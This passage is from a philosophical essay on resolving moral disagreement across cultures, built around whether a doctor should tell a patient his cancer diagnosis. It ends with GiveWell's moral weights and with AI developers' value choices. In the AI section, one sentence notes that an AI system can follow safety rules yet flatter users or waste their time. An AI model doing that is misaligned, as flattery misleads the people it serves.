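The same ten dissenting societies could thus leave her fairly sure she is wrong, or barely change her mind. The table also covers cases where the ten views come from three separate sources, and where the sources are more or less reliable.

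| How often each source is right | Ten independent sources | Three sources | One source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 70% | 0.002 | 0.41 | 0.79 |

To use the table, the doctor would need to know how many independent sources there are, which is seldom clear from history. China, Korea, Japan and Vietnam all drew on the Confucian classics, so they should count as fewer than four sources. But they should probably count as more than one, because each had centuries to reconsider the view it inherited, and a society that examines such a view and keeps it adds some evidence. Societies with no contact may also make the same mistake. If families everywhere dread breaking bad news, they will tend to favour silence whether or not it is best for the patient.

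She would also need to know how often societies are right about ethics, and nobody can measure that without already knowing the right answers. A small error in her estimate matters a great deal when there are ten sources. If societies were right only 40% of the time, ten independent dissents would raise her credence in her own view to 0.998.

Her starting confidence needs the same scrutiny. If her only reason for telling patients is that she grew up in a society that does so, and that society is also right 60% of the time, her confidence should have started at 0.6, not 0.9. A single independent society on the other side would then lower it to 0.5. She also has to count the societies that agree with her, since ten of those, equally reliable and independent, would cancel out the ten that disagree.

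It is unclear what counts as one society's opinion. In Los Angeles, 47% of the older Korean Americans surveyed thought that the doctor should tell the patient his diagnosis. Recording the group as one vote against telling him would leave out the views of nearly half its members. Counting individuals instead would give large countries most of the votes, and people in the same country have usually learned their views from one another, so their opinions are not independent.

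All of this assumes that the ten societies are answering the doctor's question. Suppose that in six of them, neighbours shun anyone known to have cancer, and people oppose telling patients they have it because the news gets out. As in Duncker's example of moneylending, they are judging a different act from the one she has in mind, and they might well agree with her about a patient whose neighbours would not shun him. That leaves four societies that disagree with the doctor instead of ten. If their judgments are independent, her credence falls to 0.64.

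The same applies if a society's word for "good" refers to a different property from hers, and whether it does depends on which theory of reference is right. It also applies to her allies. People who want the illness named aloud because naming it drives out a spirit would side with the doctor, but they don't support her view that a patient should direct his own life. If she checks only her opponents for misunderstandings, she will be more confident than she should be.

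She can still learn something from the six societies. She may never have asked what her patient's neighbours would do if they knew, and the answer could change her mind about telling him, even though she remains just as confident that a patient's own choice matters.

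## Proposals for whose values should govern

Suppose the doctor in the diagnosis case is 95% confident, after careful thought, that she ought to tell her patient. She may still lack the standing to tell him against his family's wishes, or his own. A man can be certain, and right, that his sister is marrying the wrong person, but that does not entitle him to cancel the wedding. People can also have standing without being right. A patient who refuses a treatment that would save his life may be making a terrible mistake, but most doctors think the decision is his.

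The doctor could take the family's moral view into account by giving it weight in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be correct. But she alone would decide how much weight that was, so this would not settle who is entitled to a say in the decision.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, asks why anyone should refrain from acting on a belief she takes to be true, out of deference to beliefs she takes to be false. His answer depends on the difference between offering people something and forcing it on them. If someone prays for his soul, he can't really complain that he would have preferred something else, but he can complain if she makes him go to church. Even if she has good grounds for her belief, she needs a justification for forcing him that doesn't depend on her own point of view, because from the outside her believing something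 is very different from its being true. This requirement doesn't oblige her to hold the belief any less firmly.

Nagel was writing about the state, but a doctor also has power over a sick man. She imposes on him whether she tells him unasked or joins in his family's silence, because either way he loses the choice of whether to know. She therefore needs some way to decide whose values to act on.

### Defer to the person affected

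One proposal is to let the patient decide, since he will live with the result and usually knows his own hopes and fears best. The doctor would ask him how much he wants to know and whom she should talk to. If she asks all her patients this before their tests, when there is nothing yet to hide, they can infer little about their condition from being asked.

Nagel considers what he would want if he were a Christian Scientist, a member of a church that relies on prayer for healing, and had a treatable illness. He thinks the religion is false, so he is inclined to give its reasons for refusing treatment no weight. But he also doesn't want other people to override his religious beliefs, whatever they are, which is a reason to defer to the patient even if the patient is wrong. He finds it hard to say which consideration should prevail.

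A more troubling objection is that people may learn to want only what they can get. The economist Amartya Sen often cites a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. A woman whose husband has always made her decisions may tell the doctor to ask him, because she has never thought she could answer for herself.

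Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) argues that a wife who eats less than her husband may be making a reasonable bargain in a household she cannot afford to leave. Khader thinks outsiders should suspect a preference if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing and would probably change under better conditions. Even then, they should work with the person to improve those conditions rather than simply overrule her. On this view, a doctor whose patient wants her husband to decide for her should talk to her alone and make sure she knows she has a choice. If she still wants him to decide, the doctor has no good reason to insist on informing her.

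Deferring to the person affected also requires a view about who is affected. In the Center for Humans and Nature's *Why We Disagree on Matters of Conscience*, the anthropologist Les Beldo describes a Native American whaler and an anti-whaling activist who disagree about hunting grey whales, though both believe the whales are intelligent, feel pain and form relationships. The activist could say that a hunt affects the whale most, but the whale can't tell anyone what it values. In the diagnosis case, the daughter could say the news affects her too, because she will nurse her father and mourn him. The doctor can answer that it affects her father more, but a family that sees the illness as happening to all of them may not accept that.

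### Defer to the group's standards

The doctor could instead follow the customs of the family's community. *The Politics of Recognition*, by the philosopher Charles Taylor, discusses the idea that people's identities depend partly on how others recognise them. If so, a hospital that treats a family's way of caring for its sick as backward may harm the family as well as insult them. Outsiders also often misunderstand what a custom means to the people who follow it.

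Relativism does not clearly support this kind of deference, though some people appeal to it as a defence. *Cultural Relativism* (Tilley, 2000) distinguishes two versions. According to *agent relativism*, an act is right if it fits the norms of the culture of the person who performs it. If the doctor's culture favours telling patients and the daughter's favours silence, the doctor acts rightly by telling the patient and the daughter acts rightly by trying to stop her. According to *appraiser relativism*, a judgement is true if it fits the norms of the culture of the person who makes it. Each woman can then truly say that the other is acting wrongly. Neither version implies that the doctor should give way.

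David Wong tried to connect relativism with tolerance by adding a *justification principle*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the principle is roughly that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. Suppose a right to free speech holds in our society, while another society restricts its newspapers for the good of the community. If relativism is true, our case for interfering may rest on values that have no authority for that society, in which case we could not justify the interference to its members.

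This argument for tolerance depends mainly on the justification principle, and relativism only widens the range of cases to which the principle applies. The argument gives a society that rejects the principle no reason to be tolerant. Wong also took the principle from Kant, who was not a relativist. In later work, Wong argues that any adequate morality must include *accommodation*, which means living peacefully with people we disagree with, learning from them and trying to compromise. This requirement also follows from the non-relativist part of his theory, the claim that every morality has to help people cooperate.

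Psychologists have found that people who accept relativism tend to be somewhat more tolerant. This finding about attitudes doesn't show that relativism is a reason to be tolerant. A realist can be equally tolerant, since believing that a neighbour is wrong does not commit anyone to interfering with him.

### Who speaks for a culture

Deferring to a group also requires knowing its standards, and members often disagree about them. HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Unforced Consensus and Dialogue Modes of Human Rights Understanding* (1997), a report on talks about human rights in Asia, ends with the question of who the partners in such a dialogue should be. Governments often readily offer to take that role. According to the Carnegie Council's *Authoritarian Culture and the Struggle for Human Rights in Thailand* (1995), the Thai government borrowed the idea of an "Asian Way" of human rights to justify its policy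 of engaging with the dictatorship in neighbouring Myanmar.

Michele Moody-Adams, who criticised Brandt's conclusions about the Hopi, argues in the same book that no culture has a single moral outlook. People everywhere question the practices they grew up with, so an outsider who reports what "the culture" believes has usually taken one side in an argument among its members. It is often the side of the older or more powerful members, because outsiders meet them first.

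In *Dislocating Cultures* (1997), Uma Narayan describes how people in India dismiss feminists as Westernised. She traces her own feminism to her childhood there, when she saw how unhappy her mother was in her husband's family. She argues that people are selective about which changes they call a betrayal of tradition. The same man may welcome foreign machines and clothes but reject a woman's demand for independence as foreign.

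In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), Susan Moller Okin describes how the French government quietly allowed immigrant men to bring several wives into the country in the 1980s without consulting the wives. When reporters finally interviewed some of the wives, they said polygamy had been barely tolerable in Africa and was unbearable in a small French flat. Okin concluded that women, especially young women, must take part in any negotiation about the rights of their group, because older women sometimes have a stake in the existing arrangement.

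Dissenters within a group can be wrong, and outsiders can be tempted to listen only to the members who already agree with them. In *Decolonizing Universalism* (2019), Khader warns Western feminists against assuming that women who oppose their own oppression also want Western-style independence. A wife may, for example, want her husband's family to stop mistreating her and still want to live with them.

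In the diagnosis case, a doctor who asks the relatives what their culture requires will learn the relatives' views, which may differ from the patient's. In the surveys from mainland China, patients favoured disclosure far more often than families did, even though both groups belonged to the same culture.

### Agree on principles for different reasons

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1987) observes that free people will go on disagreeing about the meaning and purpose of life, and that only an oppressive state could make them all accept one religion or philosophy. He therefore looks for principles of justice that they can all accept for reasons drawn from their own beliefs, and calls such agreement an *overlapping consensus*. In his example, a religious believer supports freedom of conscience because her faith teaches toleration. A follower of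 Kant or Mill supports it because of a general moral theory, and a third person thinks that political values such as fairness are enough to justify it.

One objection to Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus is that it is only a truce. Rawls replies that in a truce, each side keeps the agreement only while it lacks the power to break it. In the sixteenth century, both Catholics and Protestants thought rulers should suppress heresy, so either side would have ended toleration once it became strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, people would keep supporting the principles even if their own group became dominant.

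Taylor's *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996) extends the idea to agreement between civilisations. He separates norms of conduct from the beliefs that justify them, and thinks people could agree on the norms while disagreeing about why they are right. They might never find a shared name for the underlying value, since "dignity" may be too Western and "well-being" too vague, but Taylor thinks this wouldn't matter if they agreed about how to treat people. According to the Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996), one of his examples is the Buddhist reverence for life, which supports norms similar to those of Western humanism on a very different basis.

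Taylor also explains why the wording of a norm matters. A rule against killing applies to everyone, but a *right* to life also gives each person some control over the rule, because people can in principle waive their rights and help to enforce them. A rule against hiding diagnoses would oblige the doctor to tell every patient, whereas a patient could waive a right to know and let his daughter handle everything. The right might therefore suit the family better, even though some Asian critics think the Western language of rights is too individualistic.

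Rawls (2005) designed his principles for the main institutions of a democracy and says in *Political Liberalism* that they do not apply directly to life inside families. They therefore bear more on a hospital's rules than on what a daughter tells her father. One such rule might require doctors to ask every new patient whom to inform. A liberal could support it because it respects the patient's choice, and a Confucian because a good son, like Zengzi in the *Mencius*, finds out what his father wants.

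The doctor may also point out the Confucian reason herself. Rawls calls this *conjecture*, which means showing other people that they can accept a principle by arguing from what we think they believe. He adds that she must not be manipulative and should say openly that she doesn't share the premises. An argument from inside a tradition can be more ambitious. Rawls cites the legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im, who asks his fellow Muslims to follow the Prophet Muhammad's earlier teachings from Mecca rather than the later ones from Medina. Interpreted this way, Islamic law supports constitutional government and the equality of men and women, both of which non-Muslims can support for other reasons.

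People who accept a rule for different reasons may disagree about new cases. If the patient becomes too confused to say what he wants, the liberal might look for anything he once said about honesty, while the Confucian might think the decision now belongs to his eldest son. Taylor's proposal could still settle the ordinary cases, leaving them only the hard ones to argue about.

Deciding what people could reasonably accept is also difficult because they describe the same act differently. Nagel imagines a Catholic considering whether to restrict Protestant worship. The table lists five descriptions of this act that the Catholic would think were all true.

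| Description of the restriction | Would both sides accept that it is true? | Would both sides judge such an act the same way? |
|---|---|---|
| Saving people from eternal damnation | No | Yes |
| Promoting the true faith | No | More or less |
| Promoting the Catholic faith | Yes | No |
| Stopping people from practising their religion | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping people from doing what they want | Yes | No |

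Nagel favours the fourth description because it has some chance of passing both tests. In the diagnosis case, the closest equivalent might be "deciding what a man may know about his own illness without asking him". The daughter could accept that this describes her plan, and she might object if somebody did it to her. But she could also answer that her objection would depend on whether the news would kill her. Nagel sees that the Catholic can likewise say that whether people should be free to practise their religion depends on whether it is the true one. If so, no description passes both tests, and only the restraint he asks of believers could keep the question of truth out of the argument.

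### Rely on a shared minimum

Michael Walzer begins *Thick and Thin* (1994) by recalling watching people march through Prague in 1989 with signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once what they meant and felt he could have marched with them, though he might have disagreed with them about how to run a health service. *The Dangers of Walzer* quotes his explanation that by "justice" the marchers meant, among other things, "an end to arbitrary arrests", and objects that he is presuming to speak for people everywhere.

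According to Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, Walzer's minimum includes opposition to tyranny, brutality and the oppression of the poor. He thinks people start with full, differing moralities that turn out to share some features, rather than first agreeing on the minimum and then building on it. This partly answers the objection, because anyone can check his claim about the shared features against a particular society and could find it wrong.

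The minimum set of values in Sissela Bok's *Common Values* (1995) includes duties of mutual support, limits on violence, deceit and betrayal, and some basic rules of fairness. The daughter can appeal to the duty of support and the doctor to the limits on deceit. As with the goods that almost every society praises, people can agree on the list without agreeing on how to rank what is on it.

Defenders of a shared minimum can reply that it still rules some things out. If the brothers were hiding their dying father's diagnosis so that he would sign over his house, their deception would be inexcusable in both the doctor's tradition and the family's.

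### Use a list of capabilities, or let the public choose

Martha Nussbaum offers a fuller standard. She lists ten *capabilities*, or things that every person should be able to do or be. They include living a life of normal length, being healthy, having emotional attachments and planning one's own life. She wants governments to secure these capabilities without making anyone use them. A person who fasts, unlike one who is starving, has chosen to go without food. Similarly, the patient should be able to learn his diagnosis but may decline to hear it, and his family should not make that choice for him without asking.

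Sen helped develop the capability approach but objects to a fixed list of capabilities that theorists draw up without public discussion. He thinks the right list depends on its purpose and on what people in a society come to value when they argue about it. On his view, a town could debate what its hospitals should tell patients and whether families should have a say, and its answers might differ from the next town's.

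Nussbaum replies that leaving the list open lets a majority omit what matters most to people with little power, such as a wife's protection from violence. People who are dying would also struggle to take part in a public debate. Sen can answer that he does not mean a discussion that excludes such people, and that a town should also hear criticism from elsewhere. But someone has to decide whether the discussion was open enough, and in an authoritarian state that may be the same people who restricted it.

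Nussbaum allows each society to fill in the details of her list, and in earlier work she accepted that there may be more than one correct account of a virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a difficulty with this. Everyone has bodily appetites, for example, but societies have recommended everything from indulging them to renouncing them. If the list allows all of these, it settles very little. But the more it rules out, the more Nussbaum has to show that her choice rests on human nature and not just on the habits of her own society.

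### Follow what people would want after reflection

Peter Railton, an American philosopher, argued in 1986 that a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he were fully informed and thinking clearly. In the diagnosis case, we would imagine that the patient knew about the cancer and understood what it is like to die with and without that knowledge, then ask whether he would want his uninformed self to find out. He might not, if he decided that he had been happier before he knew.

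The doctor can't learn this by informing the patient and asking him, because that would end the ignorance he might have preferred. She can only estimate it from what he has said before and how similar patients felt once they knew. Her estimate may also depend a good deal on her own values. She will tend to imagine that he would be glad to know the truth, while his daughter imagines that he would wish he had never heard it.

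In 1995, Connie Rosati raised the deeper objection that one person may be unable to appreciate all the lives he could lead. If the patient had spent years making every decision himself, he might no longer be able to feel the comfort of leaving things to his children. If he had always left things to them, he might not see why anyone would want to decide for himself. Trying both lives might not help, because the order could affect which he preferred.

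In a more modest version, the doctor asks only what the patient would want if he were not making particular mistakes. Suppose the patient once told his wife that he would never want to hear he had cancer, because he believed it always meant dying in agony. The doctor has good reason to think he might answer differently if he knew about modern pain relief. This version is much more practical, but it no longer offers an independent way to settle the dispute, because the doctor defers to the patient after correcting his factual mistakes.

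### Can one tradition learn that another is better?

Each proposal so far is meant to supply a standard that people can use without first agreeing on a tradition. Alasdair MacIntyre thought such a standard was impossible, because people can reason only with standards they have inherited. But he also thought the defenders of a tradition could lose an argument by that tradition's own standards.

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre describes how people can come to judge a rival tradition superior to their own. The process begins with what he calls an *epistemological crisis*, when members of a tradition recognise serious problems that they can't solve with its methods. Some of them then learn a rival tradition from the inside, as people learn a second language well enough to think in it. If the rival lets them solve the problems and also explain why their own tradition was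 bound to fail at them, they have reason to think it superior. One of his examples is Galileo, whose science made it possible to understand why medieval physics and astronomy had run into their difficulties.

For example, suppose families in a town hide cancer diagnoses from patients to keep the household close. Many patients guess anyway, but they have nobody to talk to because everyone is guarding the secret. The families can see that this is a failure of closeness, but the only remedy they know is to guard the secret better. Then they meet people from another town who tell the patient with the whole family in the room, and who can explain that the secrecy was causing the loneliness. The families could adopt this practice and still believe that harmony matters most.

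The doctor's tradition might have a crisis too. Suppose her hospital tells patients everything so that they can take charge of their own care, but many of them feel abandoned with choices they can't face. The families in the first town may understand what went wrong better than the hospital does.

MacIntyre's approach probably never settles a dispute while people are still having it. He could describe Galileo's success centuries later, but an astronomer of the time could reasonably have hoped that the old theory's problems would be solved. MacIntyre doesn't say how long people should wait before giving up, and he accepts that two traditions may each continue to do well by their own standards. Even when a society changes its mind, as Japan did about telling cancer patients their diagnosis, an outsider may struggle to tell whether it learned from a rival or simply had better treatments to offer.

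Alldritt (2023), in *Fundamental Disagreement and Ethical Self-Consciousness*, adds that MacIntyre pays too little attention to individuals, who bring their own, often idiosyncratic, understanding to their social roles. The daughter may reconsider after one conversation with her father, even if the Confucian tradition as a whole has not reached a crisis. Alldritt thinks that engaging seriously with someone else's ethics means both people risk being changed by it, including the doctor.

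### Whether a procedure has to be neutral

All these procedures depend on values that some people do not put first. Deferring to the patient assumes that his choice matters more than his family's judgement. Rawls assumes that people should treat one another as free and equal, and Nussbaum includes planning one's own life in her list of central capabilities. Suppose the patient's elder brother believes that he, as head of the family, should decide what its members hear about their health. He has little reason to accept any of these procedures, because each would deny him that authority.

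In *Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls openly rejects as unreasonable any doctrine that conflicts with *reciprocity*, the requirement to offer others terms that one thinks they could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. This makes agreement easier to reach because the objections of those who would refuse it no longer count. International attempts to define and classify human rights have had similar trouble. According to Toope, in *Cultural Diversity and Human Rights*, they have done more to expose the Western philosophy at their core than to produce consensus.

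Appealing to reason or fair discussion doesn't avoid the problem either. Some pluralists say that certain basic values appeal to any rational mind, but Beldo asks whether we can use the idea of a rational mind without favouring our own thoughts and feelings. Walzer makes a similar point about the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who looks for common ground in the rules of discussion. Walzer argues that people who agree to settle moral questions by free and equal discussion already agree about a lot.

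Nagel considers the objection that imposing liberal institutions is as partial as imposing a state religion. He grants that no interpretation of impartiality stands above all moral disputes, but answers that this controversy is "at a different level". It concerns how we should treat people who disagree with us about the good, and someone can have a view about that without deciding whose idea of the good is correct. The levels do differ, but the patient's brother also has a view about how to treat people who disagree, which is that younger relatives should obey older ones. Nagel has to argue that his own view is better, not just that both views concern the same question.

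So these procedures aren't neutral, but that alone isn't a reason to reject them. If we rejected every procedure that relied on a disputed value, we would have to reject every alternative too, including leaving the decision to the head of the family or to whoever has the most power. For example, a court that hears both sides isn't neutral towards someone who thinks heretics deserve no hearing, but that is a poor reason to stop hearing both sides.

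Once the doctor gives up the claim to neutrality, she can no longer tell the brother that she is only following a fair procedure that no reasonable person could object to. She has to say that she thinks a sick man should have the first say about his own illness, and defend this as a moral claim that could be wrong. She can check whether she is applying it honestly with a version of Rawls's test for a truce, by imagining a hospital where the families had all the power and wanted her to tell patients everything. She would still have to protect a man there who asked her not to tell him.

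## How charities and AI developers have chosen whose values to follow

Charities that help millions of strangers and companies whose AI systems answer questions in dozens of countries can't ask each person what they value, so they have to decide in advance whose values to act on. Few organisations write down how they do this, but some AI developers do, as does GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the most effective charities.

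### How GiveWell weighs lives against income

GiveWell directed $397 million to health and development programmes in 2024, according to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*. Some prevent deaths from diseases such as malaria, while others reduce poverty. To compare them, GiveWell gives each outcome a number, which it calls a *moral weight*. Doubling one person's consumption for a year has a weight of 1. If preventing a child's death has a weight of 100, it counts as much as doubling 100 people's consumption for a year.

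Until 2019, GiveWell based its moral weights on the median view of its staff. That August, the weights were 48 for the death of a child under five and 85 for the death of anyone older. But the staff knew little about the lives of the people they were choosing for, and the weights changed when employees joined or left. GiveWell therefore paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey people similar to those its charities serve.

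GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes a survey in which IDinsight interviewed about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana. Interviewers asked how much they would pay, in instalments, for a medicine that cut deaths from an imaginary disease from 20 to 15 in every 1,000 people over ten years. People offered an average of $204 for medicine for a child under five. Two hundred such purchases would prevent one death, so the answers imply that a child's life is worth about $40,800. IDinsight divided this by $286, the estimated yearly consumption of people who receive cash from one of GiveWell's charities, and got a weight of 143.

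The interviewers also asked people to choose between two programmes for their community. For example, one would save six children and give $1,000 to each of five families, while the other would save five children and give $1,000 to each of ten families. The interviewers then raised the number of cash gifts to see when people would switch. About 54% switched, 38% always chose to save the extra life, even against $10 million in cash, and 8% always chose the cash. From these answers, IDinsight estimated a weight of 318 for a young child's life.

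That estimate depends heavily on how one counts the 38% who refused. If each refusal counted as exactly $10 million, the average would be at least $3.8 million, which is a weight of more than 13,000. IDinsight's method gave a much lower figure, but the refusals still largely determined it. In Ghana, where 52% always chose to save lives, the estimate was $200,877, and in Kenya, where 24% did, it was $14,499. Dividing both by $286 gives weights of about 702 and 51, so the Kenyan weight was close to the views of GiveWell's staff. But the standard errors are several times larger than the estimates, so these figures are poor evidence that the two countries differ so much.

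### The shares given to donors, staff and the people surveyed

In November 2019, GiveWell raised the weight of a death to 100 at any age, partly because of the IDinsight survey and partly because of other arguments for valuing health more highly. A year later, to set separate weights for different ages, it asked roughly 70 of its largest donors, most of them men, which age groups they would rather save from death. GiveWell (2020) based 60% of the new weights on these answers, 10% on the weights of one employee whose views were near the staff median, and 30% on a standard measure of the years of life lost with each death. GiveWell used this measure partly as a substitute for the IDinsight survey, whose results by age it found too erratic to use. In those results, seven- and eight-year-olds had a much higher value than children of six or nine.

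These shares apply only to the comparison between ages. GiveWell did not ask the donors to weigh deaths against income, and it kept the ratio of 100 to 1 that it had adopted after the survey in Kenya and Ghana. The people surveyed therefore helped to double the weight of a child's life against income, but only a rough proxy represented their views in the decision about ages.

Suppose three programmes cost the same. One saves ten children under five, another saves thirteen older people, and the third doubles the consumption of 1,300 people for a year. The table shows what each is worth under different sets of weights.

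| Source of the weights | Weight of a young child's death | Weight of an older person's death | Ten children saved | Thirteen older people saved | Consumption doubled for 1,300 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's staff, August 2019 | 48 | 85 | 480 | 1,105 | 1,300 |
| GiveWell's 2020 weights, with ages mostly from donors | 116.9 | 83.1 | 1,169 | 1,080 | 1,300 |
| IDinsight survey, payment for medicine | 143 | 118 | 1,430 | 1,534 | 1,300 |
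| IDinsight survey, choice of programme | 318 | 167 | 3,180 | 2,171 | 1,300 |

When the surveyed values replace the mostly donor-based ones, the income programme falls from first place to last. Whether the children or the older people come first then depends on which of IDinsight's two methods is used, even though mostly the same people answered both sets of questions.

The three programmes are invented, and their values are deliberately close. GiveWell found in 2019 that other plausible weights would not have changed its planned grants much in the near term. The weights matter more for programmes near GiveWell's funding cutoff. GiveWell (2025) works through a case in which it doubles the value of income. A life-saving programme rated at ten times the value of giving out cash would rise to twelve times, because it also helps children to earn more later. An income programme rated at six times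 would also rise to twelve.

### Whether respondents heard the question that IDinsight meant

IDinsight wanted the question about medicine to reveal how much people value a lower risk of death, but some respondents answered it as a question about prices. Some offered what they could afford, others gave the usual price of a vaccine, and several said they would pay less for a child because children's medicine is cheaper.

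Respondents in Kenya and Ghana also had trouble comparing risks. Only 34% could say at the first attempt whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 is the greater risk, though nearly everyone could after one or two explanations. People elsewhere make similar mistakes. GiveWell cites German experiments in which up to half of the participants compared risk reductions wrongly.

The size of the reduction also had little effect on people's answers. In a small pilot, making the vaccine 30 times as effective only about doubled what they would pay. If the same were true in the main survey, and IDinsight had described a deadlier disease and a medicine that saved 150 people in 1,000 instead of 5, people would have offered about $408. The weight of a child's life would then have been about 10 instead of 143. IDinsight had chosen the smaller reduction to match studies in other countries.

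The survey also treats life and income as separate goods, which they may not be for a family with no savings. IDinsight's *Beneficiary Profiles* (2019) describes James, a 43-year-old Ghanaian farmer who rated his life 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. He thought that a gift of $1,000 to start a business would raise his family to 6, and that help that made his child less likely to die of illness would raise them to 10 because they would not have to spend their money on treatment. GiveWell would count a prevented death and a higher income as two outcomes, but James valued the lower risk of death partly because it would protect his family's income.

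When people described better and worse lives on this ladder, they talked mostly about money and possessions, and much less about health. IDinsight notes that this makes income look more important to their well-being than their choices between programmes did. Both findings could be accurate, since a man may think that money would improve his own life most and still believe that a decent community saves a child first. Attah, another Ghanaian farmer, told IDinsight, "I will always choose for the children". But some respondents may have given the same answer because they didn't want to seem callous in front of an interviewer.

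In 2025, GiveWell paid for new pilots in Kenya and India in which IDinsight tried to improve the questions. Interviewers gave people more time to think, asked them to explain the questions back, and tried rewarding careful answers. According to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, none of this made the answers more consistent. About a quarter of the Kenyan sample still said that no number of cash gifts could outweigh one more child's life. When the choice was between cash and access to contraception for a young woman, nearly everyone refused to trade. Many who put life-saving first said they were following a moral principle, which suggests that they understood the question and rejected its premise.

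GiveWell's aim is closest to deferring to the people affected, though the young children whose lives are at stake can't answer a survey, so their neighbours answer for them. GiveWell also decides which answers it can use. It called the very high values for life unhelpful for allocating money, and thought that if they were accurate, governments in poorer countries ought to be acting very differently. This is a fair objection to a price of $10 million, but not to the view that life has no price. Someone who holds that view is following a rule, like a doctor who will never lie, rather than naming a very high price. Taken literally, the view clearly implies that GiveWell should spend nothing on raising incomes while the money could still save a life. Most respondents did not hold this view and 8% always took the opposite side, so deferring to the people affected can't settle whether it is permissible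 at all to trade lives against income.

GiveWell now gives a weight of 84 to the death of a newborn, 134 to the death of a child aged five to nine and 86 to the death of a forty-year-old. It says that its approach is unsatisfactory. According to IDinsight, GiveWell is preparing to survey more people. IDinsight also suggests letting respondents deliberate in groups, which would make the method more like the public discussion that Sen recommends.

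### Gabriel's question and Anthropic's answer

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, divided the problem for AI developers into two parts. The technical part is making a system follow any values reliably, and the other is working out which values it should follow. Even "what people want" is ambiguous, because a system could follow a person's instructions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, or the preferences they would have if they knew more.

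Gabriel thought that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept, rather than identify the true morality and build it in. He discussed looking for an overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights, asking what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society, and combining people's views, for example by voting. His approach owes most to Rawls. It leaves open what to do when these methods give different results, as they could in the diagnosis case. A consensus on human rights might give the patient a right to know, which he could waive, while a vote among the older Korean Americans surveyed in Los Angeles might narrowly reject that right.

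In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, which explains how it wants Claude to think and behave. Anthropic writes that it uses "good" and "ethical" with their ordinary meanings, whatever those are, and with whatever status the correct metaethics gives them. If the words refer to the same thing for all speakers, Anthropic means that thing. It accepts that the truth may be more complicated, and that ethics may depend on attitudes or culture or have no determinate answer in places, but it doesn't try to settle this.

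This is a sensible way to avoid relying on one theory, and it works best if a realist such as Boyd is right. But if the doctor's word for "good" refers to one property and the daughter's refers to another, the word has no single ordinary meaning, and Anthropic would have to decide whose ordinary use counts.

Anthropic is much more definite about conduct. It wants Claude to act in ways that people with many different worldviews could accept and, where moral traditions conflict, to favour the parts of them that stress cooperation and compromise. This is close to an overlapping consensus. But many people in many traditions accept white lies, such as the one Zengzi apparently told his father about the leftovers, and Anthropic's standard of honesty for Claude rules out even these.

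If the patient described his symptoms to Claude and asked whether they could mean cancer, Claude could not falsely reassure him. But the standard covers only what Claude asserts, so it doesn't settle whether Claude should help the daughter write a letter that calls the tumour a harmless lump. Claude would have to weigh how the letter would help or harm her father, which is what she and the doctor disagree about. Anthropic wrote the constitution and can revise it, so the people affected by Claude's answers have only as much say in it as the company gives them.

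### Flourishing on the user's terms

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose that developers build AI systems that actively support human flourishing as well as prevent harm. In current research, flourishing covers health, satisfaction with life, a sense of purpose, good character and close relationships. They compare current work on AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on illness and said little about living well. An AI system can follow every safety rule and still flatter its users or waste their time.

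To guard against paternalism, Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to decide what an AI system should pursue. One person may prefer a system that only follows instructions, while another may ask for one that holds him to his long-term aims, as he might ask a friend not to let him smoke. They call this "consented guidance" and contrast it with a company choosing people's higher goals for them. They also want many separate bodies to oversee AI, so that no single institution controls which values it promotes.

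The proposal comes closest to deferring to the person affected, with the community as a second authority, but in the diagnosis case the two may want different things. The daughter might also be the user, and a system that supported her idea of her family's good would help her keep the diagnosis from her father. Consent is even harder to apply before a user has expressed any wishes, because the system still needs some default behaviour. Judging by the surveys of ideal happiness, a default that pushed everyone towards the greatest possible life satisfaction would suit Germans better than Japanese people.

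### Values as part of a practice

The anthropologist Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, thinks the problem begins earlier, when developers treat values as things they can extract from people's behaviour or stated preferences. She questions the assumptions that developers can infer values from behaviour and put them into numbers, that these numbers capture what matters to people, and that a system should optimise for them. In her view, values arise through social practices and lose their meaning outside them.

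One of Schmer-Galunder's examples is the Balinese cockfight, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous. A man stakes a large part of his yearly income, at even odds, on a bird that is plainly weaker than its opponent. He does this to show loyalty to his allies and save face, but an observer who inferred his values from his bets would conclude that he was reckless or bad at judging birds. Schmer-Galunder uses the term *thin alignment* for optimising AI for such surface behaviour without its context. She favours *thick alignment*, a term she takes from the sociologist Alondra Nelson, which begins, as Duncker and Asch did, with what an act means to the people who take part in it.

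Her criticism also applies to GiveWell, which turned people's refusals to trade a life for cash into part of an average price. It applies less directly to Anthropic's constitution, which relies more on judgement in context than on a formula for the good. But even good judgement requires knowledge of the practice being judged, and a model that knows of filial piety only from books may not recognise what a particular family is doing when it calls a tumour a lump.

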